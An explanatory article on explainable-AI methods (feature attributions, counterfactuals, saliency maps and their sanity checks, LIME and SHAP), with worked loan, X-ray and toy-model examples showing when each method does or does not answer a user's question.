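# How explanation and interpretability methods become defaults regardless of suitability

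## What an explanation method is for, and what it means for one to be a default

Explainable AI is the part of machine learning research that tries to show people how a trained model behaves and why it gives its outputs. This is difficult because training adjusts thousands or billions of numbers until the outputs fit the data, and nobody writes the reasoning down, so even the developers cannot look it up. An explanation method is a procedure that produces a human-readable account of why a trained model gave an output, or of what it computes internally.

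Researchers have published many explanation methods, and a few have become the ones people try first. Whether those few should be the defaults depends on what people want from an explanation, which varies even for the same model and the same decision.

### One refused loan, three questions

Suppose a bank refuses a loan because its model rates the applicant as too risky. The applicant wants to know what to change, the developer wants to know whether the model is broken, and an auditor wants to know whether it illegally uses a trait such as race. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) drew up a similar list of people with different needs, concluded that no single approach always works best, and released a toolkit of eight methods.

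In practice, all three people may well get the same bar chart. The chart is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores each input (a column, word or pixel) for its part in one output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) works through one such refusal. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to the applicant's risk, but neither adds anything without the other. A past delinquency adds 3 points by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The scores follow the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it, which splits the 4 points evenly between credit history and credit use.

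| Factor | Score in the chart | Fall in risk if the applicant corrects it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Past delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |

US law requires the lender to state the "principal reasons" for a refusal but does not specify how to choose them. A notice listing the top two factors in this chart would name the delinquency and the inquiries, yet correcting either of the other two factors would help more. If the applicant missed approval by 3.5 points, paying down a credit card would win the loan, but clearing the delinquency would not. If the card balance was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

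The chart's arithmetic is correct, but its scores divide up responsibility for the result, and the applicant asked about something else. The bank can't fix this by always reporting the effect of each single change. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, some penalties apply when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so both would get a score of zero.

A counterfactual explanation suits the applicant better because it names a small change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. In the standard example, from Wachter and colleagues' *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), the bank refused a loan at an income of £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. Liao, Gruen and Miller's *Questioning the AI* (2020) sorted explanation methods by the question each can answer, and put scores for single inputs under "Why"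 and counterfactuals mainly under "How to be that". It is easy to treat an answer to the first question as an answer to the second. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) prints a refusal letter that a language model wrote for an applicant with a 70% risk rating against a limit of 25%. The letter names the 48-month term as the strongest driver of the refusal, then recommends a term closer to 18 months as the most effective remedy. The advice may be good, but a ranking of drivers does not show that shortening the term would be the most effective remedy.

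The chart is sometimes exactly what a developer needs. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on unseen messages. The scores showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A developer can see from this, without a theory of explanation, that the classifier would fail elsewhere.

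A chart with nothing odd in it is much weaker evidence and rules out very little. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied a class of methods that includes SHAP, the best-known method based on the Shapley value. They proved that a zero score does not imply that the model ignores the input, and that a positive score does not imply that raising the input raises the output. When they trained neural networks on standard datasets and used SHAP scores to guess which inputs the networks were sensitive to, the guesses were close to random. A high score on a suspicious input is therefore a lead, which the developer can check by changing that input and running the model again.

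Retraining causes the developer a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes a credit model whose inputs include income and the ratio of debt to income, which are closely correlated in lending data. If the developer retrains the model 20 times, changing only the random seed, SHAP can rank income first in about half the runs and the debt ratio first in the rest. The paper reports this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. Each chart may describe its own model correctly, but a developer who wants to know what the bank's approach relies on, rather than what one training run produced, gets an answer that depends on the random seed.

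The auditor is in the worst position of the three. *FairLint-DL* (2026) trained a network on a standard set of US census records and found a near-zero SHAP score for race (0.010). The network nevertheless gave its favourable prediction to one racial group at only about 56% of the rate for another, apparently because other inputs acted as proxies for race. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives a simple counterexample in which the model uses a single input and the protected trait is the square of that input. The trait's score is zero for everyone because the model doesn't use it, yet the outputs still vary with it. An auditor can learn from these scores whether the model uses the race column, but has to compare outcomes directly to learn whether applicants of different races fare differently.

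### Faithful, plausible, suitable

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its output. Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore measures plausibility.

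Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so one can always find an input where it fails to match the model, and every method fails a strict standard. But measures of the degree of faithfulness can conflict. One common test deletes the words that an explanation marks as important and records how far the model's confidence falls. Another keeps only those words and records how much of the confidence remains. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Which explanation is more faithful can therefore depend on what one takes the explanations to show, which depends on their use.

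A method is suitable if it answers its user's question accurately enough for the decision that depends on it. Faithfulness does not guarantee this. The loan chart shows exactly how the Shapley value divides the applicant's risk, but an applicant who relied on it would still fix the wrong thing. Conversely, Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlights are quite a good signal of when to trust the model, even though they are worthless as an account of it.

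### Explaining a finished model, or building a readable one

All the methods so far are post-hoc, meaning they explain a model that has already been built. The alternative is to build a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of if-then rules. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation which matched an opaque model everywhere would be the model itself, so every explanation is wrong somewhere and its users cannot tell where. On data with meaningful columns, a readable model is often just as accurate. For example, three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used by American courts that takes in more than 130 factors.

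The argument is strong for loans, where the columns have plain meanings and the bank can choose its model. Even there, someone has to test whether the model is readable. Jacovi and Goldberg recall that researchers treated attention weights, which govern how much a language model draws on each word, as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on them. With large language models, there is hardly a choice, and post-hoc methods are often the only option. In *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, prefer readable models where feasible but concede that nobody knows how to build a readable large language model.

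### Four methods

A neural network turns its input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, and its activations are the intermediate numbers in that calculation. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. It gives the rate at which the output would change if that part changed very slightly and the rest stayed the same.

Saliency maps are feature attributions for images, drawn as heat maps over the pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes them from the gradient of the model's score, so the brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the score the most.

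Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016. It makes many altered copies of one input, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. For a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu, LIME outputs a short list in which sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

SHAP, a family of methods and a software package, uses the Shapley value to divide the gap between one prediction and a reference prediction among the inputs, so that the inputs' scores add up to the gap. Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* as a single measure of feature importance that several earlier methods approximate.

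Sparse autoencoders are used to analyze a network's activations instead of its inputs. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite those activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each item, called a latent, matches one concept a person could name. The method became prominent after Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied it to a small language model in 2023.

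These methods differ in what they require of the user. LIME and some versions of SHAP only require running the model. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, call such methods model-agnostic and note that they work on any black box without access to its internals. Gradient-based saliency maps and sparse autoencoders need that access, and a sparse autoencoder must also be trained. Convenience is an advantage, and a method can spread because of it without being any better at answering a particular question.

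### How a method becomes the default

A default is the method people use unless they have a reason to choose another. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes this pattern in consumer credit. A list of principal reasons justifies a past decision, while a counterfactual guides the applicant's next attempt. People rarely discuss which of these goals to serve, or even notice that they have made a choice.

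Defaults are not bad in themselves. A shared method makes results comparable across studies, its bugs and quirks are well known, and it may have become the default because it works well or takes few resources to run. Bandwagon adoption is the narrower case of choosing a method because others use it rather than because evidence shows that it fits the task.

A method can become the default through citation, software or regulation. Researchers pick the method that earlier papers used, and their own papers give the next group a reason to do the same. A popular software package may let users run one method with a line of code, while they would have to implement the alternatives themselves. A law or an official guideline may name a method, or require a kind of output that only certain methods produce. All of this can happen without anyone checking that the method answers the user's question. Good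 methods become defaults in the same ways, so citation and download counts can't show whether a method is suitable.

If people choose an explanation method because it suits the task, their choice should change with the question, so that the applicant, the developer and the auditor do not all receive the same chart. They should use a method less after it fails a relevant test, or keep it only for the tasks where it passed, and they should be able to point to a comparison in which it beat something simpler. If people are copying one another, use would stay much the same from task to task, failed tests would make little difference, and people would give popularity as a reason, as some did in a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues. None of these signs is conclusive on its own. A method that fails one test may still be the best available for another job, and someone who copies a competent colleague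 may well end up with the right tool.

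## Saliency maps and the tests that many of them failed

Simonyan and colleagues began with a model simple enough to interpret directly. Suppose a classifier computes its score for "dog" by multiplying the brightness of each pixel by a fixed weight and adding up the results. The pixels with the largest weights matter most, so a picture of the weights is enough to explain the score. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but close to any one image it behaves roughly like such a sum, just as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. The gradient at that image gives the weights of the sum.

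### How to compute a map

To draw a map, one picks an image and a class and runs the network forward to get the class score *S*. This is the raw score, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. (A probability can also rise because the scores of other classes fall.) One then works backwards from the score to the pixels, layer by layer, using the chain rule from calculus. Developers use this procedure, backpropagation, to adjust the weights during training. Here the weights stay fixed, and the result is a slope for each colour channel of each pixel. The last step drops the signs and keeps the largest of the three channel values:

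$$M_{ij} = \max_c \left| \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ijc}} \right|$$

Here *x* with indices *i*, *j* and *c* is the value of colour channel *c* at row *i* and column *j*, and *M* is the map's brightness at that pixel.

A saliency map takes one backward pass and no extra labels, and the method was useful from the start. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, although they had not trained their network on object locations. Their error rate of 46.4% was higher than the winner's 29.9%, but lower than the 50.0% of their own entry from the year before, which they had trained specifically to locate objects.

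Plain gradient maps tend to look like speckle, and later methods mostly try to clean them up. Image networks consist largely of ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. During the backward pass, Guided Backpropagation also zeroes every negative gradient that arrives at a ReLU, which keeps only the paths that raise the score. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image, using the ordinary backward pass.

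Grad-CAM traces the class score back only to the last convolutional layer, where each channel responds to one kind of pattern and records where it occurs in the image. It averages the gradient of the score over each channel, uses these averages as weights to sum the channels, and keeps only the positive values. The result is a blurry heatmap over a region of the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this heatmap by the Guided Backpropagation map to restore pixel-level detail.

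Integrated Gradients deals with saturation. Once a pattern is strong enough, making it stronger may not raise the score any further, so its slope is zero even if it decided the outcome. The method starts from a reference input, usually a black image, and fades the real image in gradually. It averages the slopes along the way and multiplies each average by how much the pixel changed:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{x} + \alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

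The bar marks the reference input, and α runs from 0 (the reference input) to 1 (the real image). The pixels' scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two inputs.

A toy model with three pixels, *p*, *q* and *r*, shows how much the results of these methods can differ. Its score is 4·min(*p*, 0.5) + *q*, and all three pixels are at full brightness, 1. Brightening *p* raises the score only until *p* reaches 0.5, and *r* has no effect. The score is 3, and *p* accounts for 2 of it. One can build this model from ReLUs as 4·ReLU(*p*) − 4·ReLU(*p* − 0.5) + ReLU(*q*).

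| Pixel | Plain gradient | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| *q* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *r* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain gradient correctly shows that dimming *p* slightly would change nothing, but it doesn't help explain where the 3 points came from. Integrated Gradients does help, because it averages the slope over the whole fade-in. The slope is 4 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 2. Guided Backpropagation gives 4 because it discards the middle term of the ReLU version, which has a negative slope. That 4 is neither the slope at the actual image nor the pixel's contribution to the score.

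### Random weights and shuffled labels

By 2018 researchers had many saliency methods and often judged them by how good the pictures looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the pictures depended on the model. In a sanity check, researchers destroy something the explanation is supposed to depend on, then compute the explanation again. If the two explanations look alike, the method was not using what was destroyed. The same logic applies to any explanation method, and researchers later used it to test sparse autoencoders.

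In their first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers. They started at the output layer and worked down until every layer was random, recomputing the map at each stage. In a variant, they randomised a single layer and left the others intact. Their main network was Inception v3, an image classifier whose top five guesses include the right label for 93.9% of ImageNet photographs. They also tested small networks they had trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothes (Fashion MNIST).

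They compared the maps before and after in four ways. The first two used rank correlation, with and without the signs, to check whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance. The third used the structural similarity index (SSIM), from image processing, to check whether two pictures share local structure. The fourth compared the directions of edges. To calibrate these measures, they confirmed that unrelated random maps score close to zero.

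The plain gradient passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomized. Integrated Gradients had mixed results, as did a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the input. For both, the rank correlation with signs included fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But a viewer could still make out the bird from the test photograph in the maps after several rounds of randomization, and the maps also stayed similar to the originals on the other three measures. Grad-CAM also passed, according to the paper, although its structural similarity scores were among the highest, alongside those of the two methods that failed.

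For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels instead of randomising the weights, so that a picture of a zero might be labelled "seven". They trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images such a network does no better than guessing. Its plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed greatly from those of a properly trained network, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer. In the Integrated Gradients maps, many values changed sign but the digit's shape remained, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

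The appendix includes a medical example that is harder to dismiss than the ones with birds and digits. The researchers took a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays and drew a Guided Backpropagation map for one image. They then randomized all the network's weights and drew the map again, and the two maps were practically indistinguishable.

### Why an edge detector looks like an explanation

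Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing maps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no model or training data, yet its output closely resembled some saliency maps. It traces the outline of a bird in a photograph simply because the bird has edges. A viewer who knows that the network answered "bird" sees the bird highlighted and takes this as confirmation that the map explains the answer.

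Saliency maps can highlight edges even when a network's weights are random, partly because of the network's architecture. Adebayo and colleagues showed this with a tiny network that slides one 3×3 filter over a grey image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The gradient at any pixel then depends only on which nearby ReLUs are switched on. In a patch of even colour, they are all in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes, and so does the gradient. This happens whether or not the filter has learned anything.

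Methods that multiply the gradient by the input also preserve the picture in a second way. A black pixel has the value zero, so its product with any gradient is zero. On MNIST, where the background is black, the map therefore takes the shape of the digit even if the gradient is pure noise.

### The critics

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the images used in these tests. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct map of a trained network highlights the digit, and an untrained network may well respond to the digit too. If the two maps agree, the cause could be the picture rather than the method. ImageNet photographs have a milder version of the same problem because they usually show one centred object.

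So they invented tasks where the right answer lies in only part of the picture. In one, they pasted two photographs together, say an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the espresso and ignore the baboon. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient each highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one, so on these tasks the test gives no reason to prefer either method. Their evidence is mostly example maps, the kind Adebayo and colleagues had warned about, but here the experimenters had built the task and knew what a correct map looked like.

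The second objection concerns the similarity measures. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map of uncorrelated noise gets close to the best possible score when SSIM is the measure, because one sample of noise does not resemble another. Suppose a method used the network's weights to seed a random number generator and output the resulting noise as its map. Any change to the weights would change the whole map, so the method would score very well on both of the 2018 tests while explaining nothing. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave rather like noise, so the plain gradient may owe some of its success to that noisiness.

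Binder and colleagues also found a flaw in randomising a network from the top layer down. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake cannot affect the output, whether the top layers are trained or random, so a faithful map should leave it dark in both cases. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. Suppose two equally large groups of activations, one at least ten times as strong as the other, pass through random weights into a neuron one layer up. By their formula, when the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group has only about a 3% chance of exceeding it. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one layer of such a network, the class scores before and after remained clearly correlated, so a map that changed completely would have misrepresented the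 model.

The result hardest to reconcile with the 2018 ranking came from a different kind of test. Binder and colleagues blurred the image patches that each map scored highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Guided Backpropagation beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients by a wide margin. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the network's output score backwards and divides it among units in proportion to their contributions, also did well. The experiment doesn't settle which method is best, because several of the paper's authors had helped to invent LRP and blurring patches produces odd images of a kind the network never saw in training. The paper's proofs don't depend on this experiment. Binder and colleagues conclude that the sanity check can only show whether a method passes or fails, and that nobody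 should use it to rank the methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test with two new versions. One averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes much of the speckle. The other measures whether the map becomes more disordered once the whole network is random, instead of comparing the maps directly. They ran ten methods, plus a control that assigns scores at random, on four combinations of network and dataset. The rankings shifted a great deal, and Guided Backpropagation moved above the plain gradient in the disorder test.

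However, noise seems to explain only a little of the original spread between methods. Averaging out the noise shrank the largest gap in structural similarity from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The repaired tests are also still unreliable. Neither scored above 0.74 on a scale where 1 means that a test responds exactly as it should to small and large disturbances.

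All ten methods, including Guided Backpropagation, produced at least somewhat different maps when the weights changed, so all ten pass if the test is pass-or-fail. But they all scored poorly in absolute terms, and none was consistently best across the four set-ups. In some set-ups, the random control scored slightly higher than Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

Nobody in this dispute defends maps that ignore the model or has restored the case for judging maps by eye. The critics did refute the blanket verdict against Guided Backpropagation and the idea that a method is better if its maps change more. The X-ray example remains a problem, even though Yona and Greenfeld's objection applies to it, because bones dominate the image and any network might respond to them. A doctor looking at that map still can't tell whether it came from a trained network or one with random weights, so the method is unsuitable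 for those images if that is what the doctor wants to know.

### What a pass is worth

Researchers now run the check routinely, but they sometimes conclude more from it than it can support. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces a new way of drawing maps, randomises the network layer by layer, and finds low similarity. It infers that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but the seeded static described earlier would support the same inference.

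*LAYER* (2025), a study of which tissue layers in the back are linked to muscle pain, used an even weaker version of this test. It gave its network random weights, found that the average size of the saliency scores dropped significantly, and presented this as confirmation that the scores rely on what the network had learned. The drop shows that the weights affect how strong the map is, but not whether they affect which areas it highlights. An edge map multiplied by the network's average slope could also pass this test.

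Even an exact gradient may reveal very little about a model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an explanation adds for someone who already knows the model's output for one input. It defines an explanation as informative if it makes the set of models that still fit less complex, meaning less able to fit arbitrary patterns. For smooth functions in general, the gradient fails this standard, because two models can have the same output and slopes at one point and behave entirely differently a short distance away. The gradient becomes informative if one also knows that the model's slopes and curvature are small, or if the developer guarantees that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input. The proofs cover tabular data and leave images to later work, but there is little reason to expect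 a better result for an image network with no limit on its curvature.

### Where the methods stand now

In medicine, the practical question is often whether the map highlights the disease. *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared the maps of seven methods with radiologists' outlines of abnormalities. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven were significantly worse than the human experts used as a benchmark. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes, which are presumably the ones doctors most want help with.

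A map can miss the outline in this comparison for two reasons. The map may be wrong about the network, or the network may have based its diagnosis on something outside the outline, in which case a faithful map should miss. Either way, the map is unsuitable for a doctor who wants to be shown the abnormality, but a developer would need to know which reason applied.

Recent work has not produced a test that settles such questions. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised an entire network and compared the maps for 28 cases before and after. One common measure, cosine similarity, treats each map as a long list of numbers and compares the directions of the lists. For the paper's own method it was 0.963, which suggests that the maps barely changed. But rank correlation was −0.163, and the top tenth of the image regions overlapped by 0.109, about what chance would give. The maps are smooth, and smooth maps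 get high cosine scores whatever they show. The method would therefore fail the test on cosine similarity alone, but it passes on the other two measures.

Grad-CAM has had the opposite problem, with scores that looked too good to trust. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) applied the 2018 test and Hedström and colleagues' two revisions of it to Grad-CAM on three networks, and every score was zero or tiny. The paper treats low scores as good on all three tests, but it concluded that the tests are unsuited to Grad-CAM. There was reason for suspicion, because Hedström and colleagues defined the disorder test so that zero means the map became no more disordered, which is hardly a success.

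*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) contains one of the broadest recent comparisons. It tests its own family of methods against established ones on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, using 565 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn object outlines. It measures how much of each map falls on the object, how low the class score stays as the top-ranked pixels are removed, and how much the map changes when the image changes slightly.

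| Method | Share of map on the object (higher is better) | Deletion test, first 20% of pixels (lower is better) | Largest change under small input changes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 | 0.597 |
| LRP adapted to transformers | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| New method, basic setting | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| New method, tuned to find objects | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

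The plain gradient, which did so well in 2018, came last of eleven entries on these three measures and on the five others in the comparison. It has no settings to tune and most of the other entries had many, but the margin is large. The result illustrates that sensitivity to the weights is a minimum requirement and guarantees little else.

The new method in its basic setting is the steadiest entry in the table, but its maps also changed least when the authors randomised the network, keeping a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals. Steadiness is useful when a map is unaffected by irrelevant noise in the image, and much less useful when the map is also insensitive to the model. Tuning the method to find objects made it best at that task but worse at the deletion test, possibly because the network was using some of the background that the tuned map leaves out. The last row is the better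 choice for locating the object and the LRP row for finding which pixels the score depends on, but neither choice follows from a method having passed the sanity check.

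## LIME and SHAP, and the questions they do and do not answer

LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP only require running the model on altered inputs, so they work on a forest of decision trees or on a scoring system that a bank has bought and cannot inspect. Someone has to choose the alterations, and many of the problems critics have found with both methods come from that choice.

### How LIME works

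LIME first redescribes the input in units that a person can read. In a text, each unit is a word, either present or absent. In an image, it is a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, which LIME either leaves alone or turns grey. The algorithm that Ribeiro and colleagues published then takes four steps:

1. Make several thousand copies of the input, each with a random selection of units switched off.
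2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Pick a few units and fit a linear model to the weighted results, so that each chosen unit gets a coefficient.

The coefficients are the explanation. Written as an objective, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

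Here *f* is the complex model, *x* is the original input and *z* is one of the copies. *z′* is the same copy written as a list of ones and zeros, for units that are on or off. *D* measures the distance between a copy and the original, and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

The last term, Ω, is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity for any model with more than *K* units, so the explanation never has more than *K* entries. Finding the best *K* units exactly would take too long, so they selected units with the lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refitted the model on those units by least squares. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of the Inception image network took about ten minutes.

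LIME's kernel width can change the sign of a coefficient. Suppose a model has one numeric input *x* and the output *x*³ − 3*x*, and we want to explain its output at *x* = 0. LIME can make its copies of the input by nudging the value up and down. If the weighted copies form a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation *s*, the best straight line through the results has a slope of 3*s*² − 3, which is negative when *s* is below 1 and positive when *s* is above 1.

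| Spread of the weighted copies (*s*) | Slope that LIME would report |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.25 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 |

The model's output falls as *x* passes through 0 but climbs steeply further out, and with a wide kernel the distant copies dominate the fit. Each line is the best fit for its own neighbourhood. A user who sees only the coefficient can't tell whether it describes a small change or a large one.

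Random sampling also affects the slope. With 100 equally weighted copies and a spread of 1, the slope should be 0, but sampling typically moves it by roughly 0.6 in either direction, so two runs may well give slopes with opposite signs. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because distant copies get little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. More copies would reduce the sampling error, but they would not help anyone choose the width.

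Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two further limits. The units may be unable to represent what the model does. For example, no single patch explains why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The model's output may also curve so sharply near the input that no straight line fits it. In the second case, LIME can at least measure how badly its line fits the copies and report that to the user.

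Within these limits, the original evidence for LIME was good. Ribeiro and colleagues trained readable classifiers on product reviews and restricted them to at most ten words per review, so they knew which words each classifier used. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. The researchers also deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. An explanation that shows only a patch of snow is hard to misread, though some of the change may reflect second thoughts, since the same students answered both times.

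### How SHAP divides a prediction

The Shapley value comes from a problem about sharing a team's earnings. Imagine that the players join the team one at a time, and credit each player with the amount by which earnings rise when they join. The credit depends on the order, so one averages it over every possible order. In SHAP the players are the inputs, and the earnings *v*(*S*) are the output one would expect from the model if one knew only the inputs in the set *S*. The score of input *i* is

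$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *N* is the set of all *n* inputs. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) sets out the axioms behind the formula. Two players who always add the same amount get the same score (symmetry), and a player who never adds anything gets zero (dummy). If two games are added together, each player's scores add up as well (additivity). The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the whole amount that satisfies all three. This result depends heavily on additivity, which Kumar and colleagues note that game theorists regard as more questionable than the other two axioms. Additivity is much easier to justify for a model that adds up separate effects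 than for one that doesn't.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* derives the same formula from a slightly different list of properties, including consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other inputs, the input's score must not fall. LIME's hand-picked weights can violate consistency or produce scores that do not add up to the prediction.

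Twenty inputs already have more than a million combinations, so SHAP usually has to take shortcuts. KernelSHAP, the version that works on any model, borrows LIME's regression. It switches inputs on and off, runs the model and fits a linear model to the results. But it has no kernel width, because the weight of a combination depends only on how many of the *n* inputs are switched on. For *k* inputs, the weight is

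$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

With four inputs, each combination of one or three inputs gets a weight of 1/4, and each combination of two gets 1/8. The formula gives an infinite weight when every input is on or every input is off, which forces the scores to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Running the regression on all the combinations would return the exact Shapley values, but in practice KernelSHAP uses a sample of the combinations.

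Most models cannot run with an input missing, so KernelSHAP fills the gaps with values from other rows of data, known as background data. It does this without accounting for any relation between the known inputs and the missing ones. SHAP is defined using the model's expected output *given* the known inputs, so KernelSHAP's estimates fit the definition if the inputs are independent but not if they are correlated.

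TreeSHAP is a faster algorithm for models built from decision trees. When a tree splits on a known input, the algorithm follows the matching branch. If the input is unknown, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. Another variant uses background data, as KernelSHAP does.

### Two identical columns

A small example shows how much an explanation depends on how we fill in missing inputs. A model takes two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and outputs *x*₁. The second input is an exact copy of the first, and both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. We want to explain the output when both are 1. We can fill in a missing input by drawing it independently of the known inputs, or by drawing it from cases where the known inputs have the same values.

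| | Absent inputs drawn independently | Absent inputs drawn given the known ones |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected output, only *x*₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| Expected output, only *x*₂ known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of *x*₁** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Score of *x*₂** | **0** | **0.25** |

In the first column, learning *x*₁ raises the expected output by 0.5 in either order, and learning *x*₂ never changes it. In the second column, learning either input first raises the expected output by 0.5, and learning the other then adds nothing. Each input therefore gets 0.5 in one order and 0 in the other, which averages to 0.25.

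The first pair of scores shows whether the model uses *x*₂, and the second shows whether *x*₂ carries information about the output. Both are correct Shapley values and satisfy every axiom, because the axioms only specify how to divide the earnings once somebody has defined them. Suppose *x*₂ is an applicant's race and *x*₁ is a neighbourhood code that matches it perfectly. An auditor using the first definition would report that race plays no part, while an auditor using the second would give it half the credit.

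Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list a third option, replacing absent inputs with the values from one fixed reference case. If the reference is (0, 0), the scores in this example become 1 and 0. Sarpong and Commey also note that the first two definitions are only guaranteed to agree when the inputs are independent.

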